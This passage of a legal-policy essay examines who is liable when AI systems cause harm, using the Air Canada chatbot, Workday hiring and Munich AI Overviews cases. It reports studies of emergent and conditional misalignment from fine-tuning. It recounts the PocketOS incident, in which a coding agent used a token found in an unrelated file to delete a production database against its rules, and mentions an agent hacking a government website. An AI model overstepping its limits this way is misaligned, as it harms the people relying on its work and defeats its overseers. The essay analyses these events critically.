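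Replications differ on how common the problem is. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared training on insecure code with training on secure code in four model families, and alignment fell after the insecure-code training in all four. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, where deception rose by 23.1 percentage points, but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. Some of the difference may come from what researchers count. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which covers eight models and thirteen datasets, warns that two fine-tuned models with the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in entirely different ways.

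There are several explanations, and more than one may be right. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that the model learned something like an unpleasant character before the fine-tuning, and that narrow bad examples bring it out. Others think that new training overwrites part of the earlier safety training. The fine-tuner may also have trained for too long. Stopping early removed the problem in one model, but in another it only suppressed the symptoms.

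These explanations suggest different precautions. If overtraining is the cause, a fine-tuner should stop training sooner, which takes no extra work. If the examples bring out a bad character in the model, the fine-tuner should check the examples more closely. Zhang and colleagues generally found that models became more misaligned as they fitted their narrow training data more closely. Changing the training schedule didn't produce a clearly safer model that had learned the task equally well.

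Choosing good examples may not be enough to prevent misalignment either. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions. Even the most upvoted answers caused some misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones. More generally, fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it to.

Most of these experiments used data that researchers picked because it was bad, so the results reveal little about how often commercial fine-tuning goes wrong. The letting firm's model probably never became hostile to anyone. But the experiments show that the amount of computing used to fine-tune a model is a poor predictor of how much its behaviour will change.

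### For and against counting operations

The best argument for the one-third rule is that companies can apply it. They can estimate how much computing they used from the size of the model and the data, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?*, a Commission spokesperson called the related compute test for general-purpose models fairly straightforward. The spokesperson also pointed out that many European businesses don't develop their own models. A stricter rule could require thousands of small companies to document and test changes that are mostly harmless.

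The rule is also fair to large and small models alike, since a threshold set at a fixed number of operations would disadvantage anyone who fine-tuned a large one. The Commission admits that few modifications may meet its criterion now and says the criterion is mainly meant for the future.

However, a rule that almost nobody meets does little to control risk. Hacker and Holweg, writing about an earlier draft, object that even minimal fine-tuning can change behaviour substantially. A compute threshold also misses changes such as a new system prompt, a weaker filter or a different set of documents. Hacker and Holweg would keep the threshold but add "consequence scanning", a structured review of who could be harmed and how. If the scan revealed a major risk, the modifier would become a provider however little compute it had used. This would catch dangerous small changes, but companies would lose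 some of the certainty that makes the present rule attractive, and those under time pressure may not scan thoroughly.

Pacchiardi and colleagues would measure the change in behaviour more directly. They suggest scoring the original and the modified model on several broad abilities and adding up the differences. Compute could replace these tests only after experiments had shown that it predicts their results. But their main measure would miss a model that became hostile while keeping all its abilities. They recognise that tendencies can change separately from capabilities, and leave that problem for later work.

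Schnurr's proposals, written for the think tank CERRE in June 2026, concern high-risk systems, and he does not criticise the one-third rule. He wants the Commission to base its guidance on whether a change adds risky functions or significantly alters performance, bias or robustness. The guidance would cover changes to the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards and the human oversight. It would also list examples of changes that do and don't count, as existing guidance on medical software does. Numerical thresholds could support these criteria where feasible.

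Schnurr also suggests checking from time to time whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification. Each update might be too minor to matter, but after two years the system could be very different from the one the provider assessed. He acknowledges that these checks would add to companies' costs.

His list of effects would work better than the one-third rule for general-purpose models too, at least for deciding who should test a change. The one-third rule is easier to defend for deciding who has to file documentation. The guidelines say they don't apply to liability law, so a fine-tuner can't defend against a negligence claim by showing that it used less than a third of the compute.

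### What an integrator has to check

An integrator decides what its product is for, so it has to judge whether the model suits that purpose. High scores on general tests are weak evidence that it does. A model that writes excellent emails may still be a bad choice for working out what a tenant meant if it rarely asks clarifying questions. An integrator that never read the documentation the AI Act entitled it to will struggle to argue that it couldn't have known about a limitation described there.

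The integrator also has to test the combination. Hacker and Holweg propose that the developer test the original model in general conditions and that the company adapting it test the result in its actual setting. Running the same tests on both versions would help locate a fault. They hold the adapting company responsible if only the adapted model has the fault, and the developer responsible if the original has it too. Both may be liable if the adaptation made an existing problem worse.

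This comparison can be unfair to the fine-tuner. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models with better initial alignment tended to deteriorate more after training on insecure code. A model could therefore pass every test before fine-tuning and misbehave after a little ordinary training. If the developer knew this and said nothing, it should share the responsibility. Hacker and Holweg allow for this with an exception for developers that fail to give adequate warnings.

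The comparison also requires a copy of the original model, which may no longer exist if the developer has replaced it. Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary store of unmodified models for this purpose.

An integrator should test a model with the product's real instructions, documents and tools. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then tried to repair it with 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The repaired model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but with a system prompt about coding it showed substantial misalignment on two of the eight. An integrator that tested the repaired model without its own system prompt could easily have concluded that it was safe.

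The number of tests needed depends on how often the fault appears. One trial would have been enough to expose the missing confirmation box. But if the assistant misreads one in every 200 ambiguous emails, 30 trials would miss the problem about 86% of the time (0.995³⁰ ≈ 0.86), while 600 trials would miss it about 5% of the time. Running 600 invented emails through an assistant is cheap, so the integrator can't easily claim that testing was too expensive. It should repeat the tests whenever the developer replaces the model.

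Finally, the integrator has to pass warnings on in a form its customer can use. The letting agency will probably never see the developer's documentation, so if the developer has documented that the model rarely asks for clarification, the integrator should tell the agency to have a person approve cancellations. A line at the bottom of the screen saying that AI can make mistakes would not be enough. Even a clear warning is a poor substitute for a confirmation step that the integrator could have built.

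Information also needs to flow back to the original provider. Schnurr points out that the AI Act doesn't appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell that provider. Customer complaints can also create duties. In 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for defamatory search suggestions if it failed to act after learning of them. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to apply the same principle to companies that fine-tune generative models or build on them. If another agency had already complained about a wrongful cancellation, the integrator could no longer say the next one was unexpected.

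### Models changed by strangers

Anyone can download a model's published weights, change them and upload the result under a pseudonym. An integrator may pick that version because it is free and does well on tests. If it causes harm and tracing leads to the person who changed the weights, that person may be impossible to find, whereas a specialist firm with an office can at least be asked what it did.

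The original developer can be found, and it knew that people would alter its model. But it didn't choose this alteration and can't reverse it. Hacker and Holweg would generally not hold the developer liable for a fault that the modification introduced, provided it had no control over the modified model and gave adequate instructions. They also note that a manufacturer can be liable for failing to guard against foreseeable alterations. The developer's position is therefore weaker if the alteration was easy to foresee and the developer ignored a practical way to make it harder.

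The stranger may have no duties as a provider even if somebody identifies them. Hacker and Holweg imagine someone fine-tuning a powerful model on hate speech, and argue that this person must have duties because otherwise nobody would have to assess the new risk. Such a fine-tune would fall far below the one-third threshold, so the final guidelines could create the gap that Hacker and Holweg feared. The Commission calls its criterion "indicative", which leaves some room to treat a small but dangerous change differently. Victims can't use the Product Liability Directive against a hobbyist either, because it exempts non-commercial open-source software.

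The exemption doesn't protect an integrator that builds the software into a commercial product. The integrator can be liable for the defect as the product's manufacturer, with little prospect of recovering the money from an anonymous volunteer. The injured person can claim only from the integrator, and perhaps from the business that used its product.

The integrator may also have less documentation, because developers of genuinely open-source models don't have to give integrators the usual technical information unless the model has systemic risk. With published weights, the integrator can at least keep the original and modified versions and compare them for as long as it likes. But no practical number of tests can rule out bad behaviour that appears only with particular wording, which someone may have trained in deliberately.

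An integrator could reasonably accept that risk in a tool that suggests titles for property adverts. Accepting it would be much harder to defend in an assistant that can end tenancies, especially if the integrator could have done its own fine-tuning on the developer's release.

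## Deployers: putting an AI system to work on other people

The letting agency's tenant has never heard of the integrator or the model developer. The agency writes to her and manages her flat, so she will complain to it first. Most injured people will start with the deployer for the same reason. A few courts and tribunals have considered when a deployer must answer for what its AI system did.

### What the deployer decides

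A deployer chooses the system's task and the people it affects, and those people often can't avoid the system. An airline passenger who distrusts a chatbot can phone the airline instead, but a tenant can't choose another letting agency, and a job applicant may never learn that software read her application.

The deployer also decides how much power the system has over the outcome. The letting assistant could draft a cancellation, recommend one or carry it out. A recommendation can have the same effect as a decision if nobody has time to disagree with it, so it matters how many staff supervise the system and whether they can reverse its mistakes. Article 26 of the AI Act will turn some of these choices into duties for high-risk systems. The general law applies to everything else.

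In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Brinsa (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a complaint-handling agent to draft a reply to a customer. The deployer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the application's developer has set it to send messages without confirmation. If the agent then discloses private information, the user's request explains very little of what went wrong.

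There are four main ways to make a deployer liable for harm like this:

| Legal route | What the injured person has to show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The output is the firm's own statement | The firm put the words in front of people and they were wrong | Does little for harm that doesn't come from words |
| Negligence | The firm chose, set up or supervised the system carelessly | A careful firm owes nothing |
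| A duty the firm can't delegate | The firm had to answer for the job, whoever did it | Few relationships create such a duty |
| Vicarious liability | Someone working for the firm committed a wrong | Software can't commit one |

### The chatbot's words as the airline's words

The best-known case, over a few hundred dollars, began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights after his grandmother died. According to DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice*, the chatbot suggested that he could pay the normal fare and apply for the cheaper bereavement rate after travelling. It also linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt applied after his trip, and Air Canada refused. Business Law Today reports that the airline later admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that the link led to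 the correct rule.

Moffatt took his claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes. Air Canada argued that he could have found the right information elsewhere on the site, and that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took the second argument to be a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called that "a remarkable submission", in a passage quoted by the law firm Lerners. In his view, the chatbot was part of the website, and Air Canada was responsible for all of it. The airline did not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another.

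Air Canada's argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a person, since companies are routinely liable for what their staff tell customers.

Rivers found that Air Canada had committed negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care but carelessly gave him misleading information, and he lost money by relying on it. Rivers awarded him C$650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

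The decision does not make a company liable for every chatbot mistake. Rivers first treated the chatbot's words as the airline's own and then asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make them accurate. An airline with records of regular testing might have won on the second question.

Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step from older law on pre-programmed tools. In a message to other academic lawyers, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), the legal scholar Hedley found the analysis rather superficial and pointed out that this was a low-level decision. Other courts don't have to follow it. Air Canada also gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the case offers little guidance on modern language models in particular.

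### Google's summaries in Munich

Moffatt had asked the chatbot a question, but two German publishing companies sued Google over answers that its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, gave to other people. The summaries had wrongly linked the companies to scams and shady business practices, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

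On 28 May 2026, in a judgment that the press reported in June, the Munich Regional Court I issued a preliminary injunction. It prohibits Google from repeating the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation. Google had relied on the protection that German law gives to companies that merely host or find other people's content. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* sets out the court's reasons for refusing it:

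- The summaries were in Google's own words.
- They contained claims that appeared in none of the sources.
- Treating them like search results would leave the victims with no legal remedy.

The second and third reasons are connected. If Google links to a website that publishes a lie, the victim can sue the website, but there is no website to sue if the lie first appears in the summary.

Google also argued that users could check the answers themselves. Canadian Lawyer's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* reports that the court rejected this argument because the summaries were self-contained and gave readers no hint of other interpretations or unreliable content. The court added that the argument made Google's feature look untrustworthy.

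This goes further than the 2013 German ruling on Google's search suggestions, which made the company liable if it failed to act after learning that a suggestion was defamatory. However, the newer ruling is an early decision by a regional court, and Google said it would appeal, according to the magazine Security Management. The magazine also reports that the court gave AI-generated statements no free-speech protection because an algorithm produced them. That is in tension with calling the summaries Google's own words, and an appeal court may have to resolve it.

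Google built the model and the product and ran the service, so the court didn't have to choose between parties. If a newspaper put another company's model on its website to write summaries, the same reasoning would point first to the newspaper, because readers would get the summaries from the newspaper.

Attributing output to a firm in this way helps the tenant in the letting case less, because the assistant harmed her by closing a record, not by telling her something false. The stranger in her flat, who relied on an advert that wrongly offered it for rent, may have a better claim of this kind.

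### Choosing and supervising the system carefully

In a negligence claim over a closed tenancy, the court would look at the agency's own conduct, including whether it tried the assistant on some of its old emails before giving it access to live records, whether anyone reviewed the cancellations, and what happened when a tenant complained.

No firm can take every possible precaution. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a test in 1947 that lawyers still use to think about this. A party is careless if it leaves out a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

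**B < P × L**

Suppose that 180 of the agency's 400 tenancies end each year, the assistant wrongly closes one for every 200 it closes correctly, and each mistake costs £3,000. The expected loss is about 0.9 × £3,000 = £2,700 a year. Checking each closure for two minutes would take a clerk six hours a year and cost £120 at £20 an hour. Even if the clerk misses a third of the mistakes, the checks prevent about £1,800 of harm a year, 15 times their cost. These figures are invented, and English courts weigh such factors without a formula, but that ratio would have to be overstated by a factor of 15 before skipping the checks looked sensible.

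Reasonable care would be different for an airline chatbot that has a million conversations a year. Nobody can read them all, so the airline would need to test the chatbot on questions where a wrong answer could cost customers money, read a sample of real conversations and act on complaints. It could also have the chatbot show the refund policy word for word instead of explaining it.

### Duties a firm can't hand over

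An organisation can be liable for a contractor's negligence even if it chose the contractor carefully. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old girl had suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by an outside contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that the council couldn't discharge its duty to her just by hiring a competent contractor, so it would be liable if the contractor's staff had been negligent.

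The court kept such duties narrow. They mainly protect vulnerable or dependent people who are in the defendant's care and have no control over how the defendant does the job. The contractor must also have been negligent in the very task the defendant handed over.

A hospital that used an AI system to monitor unconscious patients would fit most of that description, but software can't be negligent. A judge could look for carelessness by the vendor or a nurse, or could hold that the hospital had to make sure its patients were monitored carefully and had failed to. The second answer seems better, because the patient's position is the same either way, but it would go a step beyond *Woodland*.

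The tenant is not in anyone's care in this sense, but her tenancy agreement gives her similar protection. In English law, a tenancy includes the landlord's promise not to interfere with the tenant's possession. Letting the flat to somebody else breaks that promise, whether a clerk or a program made the mistake. She can therefore claim from her landlord, which is probably her best option, and the landlord can take it up with the agency.

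### Vicarious liability and the missing employee

An employer is generally liable for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired, trained and supervised them well. Suppose a clerk had read the tenant's email, carelessly missed the part about August and closed her tenancy. If the clerk owed her a duty of care, the agency would be liable for the clerk's negligence, and the tenant wouldn't need to show that the agency's managers did anything wrong.

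Now the agency gives the clerk's job to an AI assistant, which misreads the email in the same way. Since the assistant is not a legal person, it can't commit a wrong that the agency would be liable for, so the tenant has to prove that the agency itself was careless. Automating the job has made the agency harder to sue, even though the tenant's loss is the same.

It is strange to reward companies for replacing staff in this way. The law professor Mihailis Diamantis has proposed that companies should answer for some algorithms as they do for employees. A court that accepted the idea would still need to decide what counts as carelessness by software. For emails, it could compare the software with a competent clerk, who would have asked the tenant what she meant. That comparison would not be available for work that no human does, such as pricing thousands of products every second.

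Vicarious liability still applies to the people around the system. If a supervisor ignored a warning about the cancellation, the agency would answer for the supervisor's negligence. But this gives the tenant's lawyer a reason to look for a careless individual when the fault lay in the set-up, so the person closest to the system ends up with the blame.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that AI requires targeted changes to tort law rather than a new system. He thinks many scholars exaggerate how disruptive AI is. Causation, for instance, is also uncertain in medical malpractice, where nobody may know whether proper treatment would have saved the patient, and courts have found ways to deal with it. The gap left when software replaces an employee also looks manageable. A legislature could close it with one rule making a firm liable for its software's mistakes whenever it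 would have been liable for the same mistake by an employee.

### Mobley v. Workday: suing the vendor as an agent

Software can't be anyone's legal agent, but the company that supplies it can. An American case about hiring depends on this.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs with companies that screened applicants on Workday's platform. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) recounts that they all rejected him, often within minutes and frequently before any human at the employer had opened his file. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

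Workday replied that it only provided software and was not his employer. But federal laws against job discrimination define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the claim continue on that basis. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that Workday's customers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. The degree of automation mattered a great deal, because a company that sells spreadsheets doesn't become an employer's agent when a manager uses one to rank applicants.

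According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the judge also wanted to avoid a loophole that would let an employer pass its screening to a vendor the discrimination laws didn't cover. The federal agency that enforces these laws supported Mobley's argument.

The surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed other people with similar age claims to join. SGR's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* reports that the court has since approved a notice to potentially millions of possible claimants and ordered Workday to produce its customer list.

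In January 2026, Workday tried again to end or narrow the case. HR Dive reports that the company argued that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, as two federal appeals courts have held. If a higher court agrees, the age claims will fail whether or not Workday was an agent. According to the lawyer Bussing in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the court's 6 March order did little and let the case continue.

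Mobley and the other plaintiffs filed a third amended complaint later that month. Workday objected that they still had not properly connected their claims to California and had added allegations without permission. Judge Lin rejected most of these objections, according to the law firm Duane Morris. The ruling, which Fellows (2026) discussed by 2 July in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*, was largely procedural. The judge had found the agency theory plausible, but nobody had yet proved that Workday was the employers' agent or that its tools discriminated.

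Suing the vendor makes practical sense because each employer rejected Mobley only once, and one rejection proves very little. Any pattern across a hundred employers would show up most clearly in Workday's data. But making the vendor liable does not excuse its customers. The employers chose to use the screening tools and were still the ones hiring, so an applicant may be able to sue both.

### California bars one excuse

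California now bars by statute the kind of argument that Rivers thought Air Canada was making. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Unions supported the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology industry group TechNet opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*.

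The statute creates no new duty to compensate, and it leaves a lot open. The text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* preserves every other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, as well as evidence about the comparative fault of others. If the letting agency were in Sacramento, it couldn't simply say that the assistant made the decision. But it could still argue that:

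- the tenant would have lost the flat anyway
- nobody could reasonably have expected this kind of mistake
- the integrator was more at fault, because it left out the confirmation step

The argument about foreseeability comes close to bringing the barred defence back, because "it acted on its own" and "nobody could have predicted what it would do" often amount to the same claim. The tenant can do little to rebut a claim that the software had a mind of its own, but she can answer the foreseeability argument with evidence, because it depends on what the agency knew or should have found out. She could show, for example, that assistants like this one had closed the wrong tenancies before.

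The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted", which seems right. Few judges would have accepted the excuse anyway, so the statute mainly helps by stopping defendants from litigating the excuse for a year.

### The man with the hammer

Federal officials have begun to talk in a similar way. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. When asked at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026 about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government website, he said he would resist "anthropomorphizing of these tools". He objected to the idea that agents break loose or have desires of their own, and said that "the man who wielded the hammer" should suffer the consequences. Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) reproduces his remarks at length.

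Ferguson also oversimplified when he claimed that in many of these incidents the audit trails show that people had instructed the agents to do what they did. OpenAI told its models to solve hacking problems in a test environment, not to break into Hugging Face, and Anthropic partly blamed its own model's motivated reasoning. But Ferguson's conclusion about responsibility doesn't depend on that claim, because a company that gives software the means to cause harm bears some responsibility even if the software doesn't follow its instructions.

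The hammer comparison fits a lone user better than a supply chain. In the letting case, the agency, its employee and the integrator could each say that someone else was using the tool. Ferguson's record suggests that he would not automatically blame the toolmaker. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. As Brinsa summarises his view, a provider of a product with lawful uses is responsible only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to break the law.

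Ferguson's remarks are not law, but he runs the FTC, which can act on them. On 30 September the FTC confirmed that it was investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic (Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026)). In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan reads Ferguson's position as a warning to all businesses that use agents, and suggests they will need logs of who authorised a task and with what permissions.

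### Faults the deployer can't see

A deployer might fairly object that this makes it answer for other companies' mistakes. The model learned from the fine-tuner's emails that "giving notice" means moving out. The agency had no way to find that by inspecting the model's internals, and it probably had no right to inspect them.

A deployer can notice a fault in a system's results even when nobody can locate it in the model. Suppose an employer's software screens 1,000 men and 600 women, and passes 300 of the men (30%) and 108 of the women (18%). The women's pass rate is 60% of the men's, and American regulators have long treated anything below 80% as a warning sign. The employer could check this in five minutes with a spreadsheet. It still has to find out whether the gap has a lawful explanation, but it can't say that it had no way to notice it.

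This works less well for a small firm. A business that hires three people a year will never have enough applicants to see a pattern, while the vendor may have millions. The most the small firm can sensibly do is ask the vendor for its figures and be wary if the vendor refuses.

A deployer can also limit a system it doesn't understand. The letting agency could have required a clerk's approval for every closure without knowing anything about language models. The less a firm can find out about a system, the stronger its reason to keep the system away from decisions that are hard to reverse.

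Some faults will get past even a careful deployer. If the agency had tested the assistant and had a clerk check each closure, it would have a good defence to a negligence claim over a rare mistake that still got through. Someone must still bear the loss, and the choice may be between the agency and the tenant. Herbosch contrasts a driver who chooses to use an autonomous vehicle with a patient who doesn't know that the hospital is using AI on her. The tenant is much more like the patient. The agency chose the assistant, saved money by using it and could have refused to buy it, so it seems fairer for the agency to bear the loss.

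The case for making deployers pay regardless of fault is weaker when most of the benefit goes to other people, a problem Herbosch calls "benefit externalization". A hospital may earn nothing extra from a diagnostic tool that saves lives. If it has to pay for every error the tool makes, it may stop using the tool even though it helps patients on the whole. This argument doesn't apply to a letting agency that uses AI to spend less on clerks, because the agency itself benefits from the savings. But a small agency that can't recover the money from its suppliers could end up paying for a fault that a much larger company built into the product.

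## Tool providers: access, credentials and permissions

A deployer that can't inspect a model can still restrict what the model can do, but only with the controls its tool providers offer. The letting agency gave its assistant a clerk's login. If the records company offered no login that allowed updating tenancies but not ending them, the agency had no safer one to choose.

### How an agent gets access

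A language model only produces text. For an agent to delete a file, the software around the model has to turn some of that text into a request and send it to another program. The request usually goes through an application programming interface (API), a set of operations that a company lets other programs carry out on its systems. The request normally includes a credential such as a token, a long string of characters that gives access to whoever holds it.

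| Element | What it does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Offers operations, such as "close tenancy" | The tool provider |
| Credential | Shows which account a request comes from | The tool provider issues it; the customer chooses the type and where to keep it |
| Permissions | Limit what a credential can do | The tool provider decides which limits exist; the customer picks among them |
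| The agent's reach | Determines which files, credentials and commands the agent can use | The integrator and the deployer |

Written instructions are weaker safeguards than technical limits on an agent's access. An instruction never to delete anything works only if the model follows it, while a token without delete permission blocks the deletion regardless. Brinsa draws this distinction from an April 2026 accident in which an agent broke its written rules and its token still allowed the action.

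### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. On Friday 24 April, a coding agent was doing a routine job for the company in a staging environment, where programmers test changes before customers see them. The agent came from Cursor, an AI programming software company, and ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

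The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's systems. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found a Railway token in a file unrelated to its task and used it to send one request. The volume held the live database, and Railway's API deleted the volume immediately. This took nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane.

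The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that no longer had any record of them. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway gave its own account in a post by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both sides agree that the token was valid, that nobody told the agent to delete the database, and that the API deleted it without any way to undo the request. They differ on other points:

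| | Crane (PocketOS) | Abdelwahab (Railway) |
|---|---|---|
| The token | PocketOS created it to manage web domains, and nothing warned that it could delete volumes. Every token in effect has full access. | Narrower tokens existed. This one had the widest scope, though Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. |
| The backups | Railway kept them in the same volume, so they went too. | Railway also keeps disaster backups off-site. The deletion made backups look unavailable in the dashboard. |
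| Recovery | After more than 30 hours, Railway couldn't say whether it was possible. | Railway recovered all the data. |

The last disagreement exists mostly because Crane wrote before the recovery. Both writers also had interests to protect. Crane had already contacted lawyers, and Abdelwahab's post promotes Railway's own products for AI agents.

The agent's "confession" is the most famous part of the story and the weakest evidence. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it produced what he calls a confession, listing the rules it had broken. A model asked to explain itself writes a plausible explanation, which may have little to do with what caused the behaviour, and The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* rightly advised readers to be sceptical of such details. The most specific rule in the confession prohibits destructive commands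 in git, a program for tracking versions of code. Deleting a cloud volume isn't a git command, so read literally, that rule didn't cover what the agent did.

### Who has to explain what

All four companies' precautions were partly meant to prevent the loss of customers' data, and no person made a free and informed choice to delete this database. So none of the companies is excused under the fourth or fifth tracing question. The companies differ in what they set up, what they knew and controlled, and what their roles required.

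Anthropic trained a model that, when something blocked its task, looked for a way around the obstacle. Only Anthropic could change that tendency by retraining the model, but it knew nothing about PocketOS and gave the agent no access. Its role required it to test whether its coding models use credentials that nobody has given them, and to tell companies like Cursor what it found. How well Anthropic can defend its part depends on those tests and warnings. Months later, it attributed a different set of incidents partly to its models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a task, but that doesn't show what it knew in April.

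Cursor built the software that let the model read files and run commands, and advertised guardrails that could stop commands from destroying production systems. Crane reports that a Cursor team member acknowledged a "critical bug" in December 2025, after an agent deleted files despite an instruction to run nothing. If so, Cursor knew that written instructions could fail, and its role called for a barrier outside the model. Such a barrier is harder to build than it sounds, because the destructive command was an ordinary web request that contained the deletion. Cursor could still have required approval before the agent used a credential from an unrelated file. Crane doesn't say whether PocketOS had set Cursor to ask before running commands. If PocketOS had turned that setting off, Cursor has a stronger defense.

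Railway designed the API, the tokens and the backups, and it was encouraging customers to connect AI agents to its platform. It also knew that deletion through the API was final. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked about a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS accident. An employee replied that the API deleted volumes immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour recovery window covered only deletions in the dashboard. Yet Crane quotes Railway's chief executive as telling him that what happened to PocketOS "1000% shouldn't be possible".

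A company that stores other people's databases should guard against accidental deletion, and the dashboard shows that Railway already knew how. PocketOS's decision to store the token doesn't excuse Railway, because by Crane's account PocketOS didn't know what the token could do.

PocketOS left the token where the agent could read it and let the agent work without anyone checking each command. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the accident partly to a decision to give the agent production access. Crane's account suggests a less deliberate mistake, that PocketOS left the token accessible without knowing what it allowed. But PocketOS could have found out. Crane acknowledges that Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups. A company whose customers can't operate without its database should also keep a copy elsewhere.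 The rental firms would complain to PocketOS first, and how much PocketOS could recover from its suppliers would depend partly on any liability caps in their contracts.

Railway and PocketOS have the most to explain. Railway probably has more to explain than PocketOS because it knew about the danger and could remove it for every customer at once.

Railway did so within days. Deletions through the API now wait 48 hours, as they already did in the dashboard, and Railway delays deleting the backups too. It promised to make clearer what each token can do. American courts generally don't let a claimant use a later repair to prove negligence, since that would discourage repairs. The dashboard's earlier 48-hour window is therefore better evidence against Railway than the fix. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that PocketOS and Railway were both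 working to improve Railway's tools. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab mentions a change by Cursor or Anthropic.

### What a tool provider should arrange

Abdelwahab describes how Railway's API had always worked: "you authenticate, you call a mutation, the mutation runs." A mutation is a request that changes something. On this view, a tool carries out any request made with a valid credential, and whoever holds the credential answers for the result.

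Providers have good reasons to carry out requests as sent. Companies run automated jobs every night that depend on an API doing exactly what they ask, and a provider often can't tell an agent from an ordinary script. The customer also decides who gets the token. But a provider that invites agents onto its platform can't keep assuming that whoever sends a destructive request understands it. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below* argued that instant deletion might once have been acceptable, because people rarely deleted whole volumes through an API without knowing the consequences, whereas agents are overeager to solve the problem.

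Narrow credentials are the most obvious precaution. Railway offered tokens limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, but these limits might not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS. If the token managed domains for the live service, a token limited to the live environment could still have deleted the live database. PocketOS needed a token limited by operation, which could only change domains.

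Crane also wants a confirmation step that an agent can't complete alone, such as a code sent by text message. That works for rare requests, but a company that deletes hundreds of test volumes a night can't answer hundreds of texts. A delay avoids this problem because nobody has to be present when the request arrives. But it helps only if somebody notices in time. Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes, but the tenant in the letting case was away for a month, so a two-day delay there would also have required a notice to the agency. Delays are also less useful for payments and emails, which often need to go out at once.

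Tool providers can also hold changes until a person approves them. In May 2026, a customer complained that Railway's built-in agent had erased a database (danniel-porto, 2026, *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*). Railway replied automatically that the screenshots showed the deletion as "Discarded", so it had never taken effect.

Backups should survive whatever destroys the original. The schedule in Railway's *Backups* keeps daily copies for six days, weekly copies for 27 days and monthly copies for 89 days, but these don't help if one request can delete them all. Off-site copies solve this, but customers need to know that these copies exist and how quickly they can retrieve them.

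Documentation matters most when someone is making a choice, so a warning on the page where PocketOS created its token would have helped more than an accurate sentence in a manual. Apart from the written agreements that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems, these expectations rest mainly on contracts and the ordinary law of negligence. They should therefore depend on the stakes, and hardly any of them should apply to a weather service that only answers questions.

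### Delegation envelopes

A token check asks whether the credential is valid, which leaves out most of what people mean by permission. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose a fuller test. Their "delegation envelope" is the set of actions that an agent may take without asking, and an action belongs to it only if it passes four checks:

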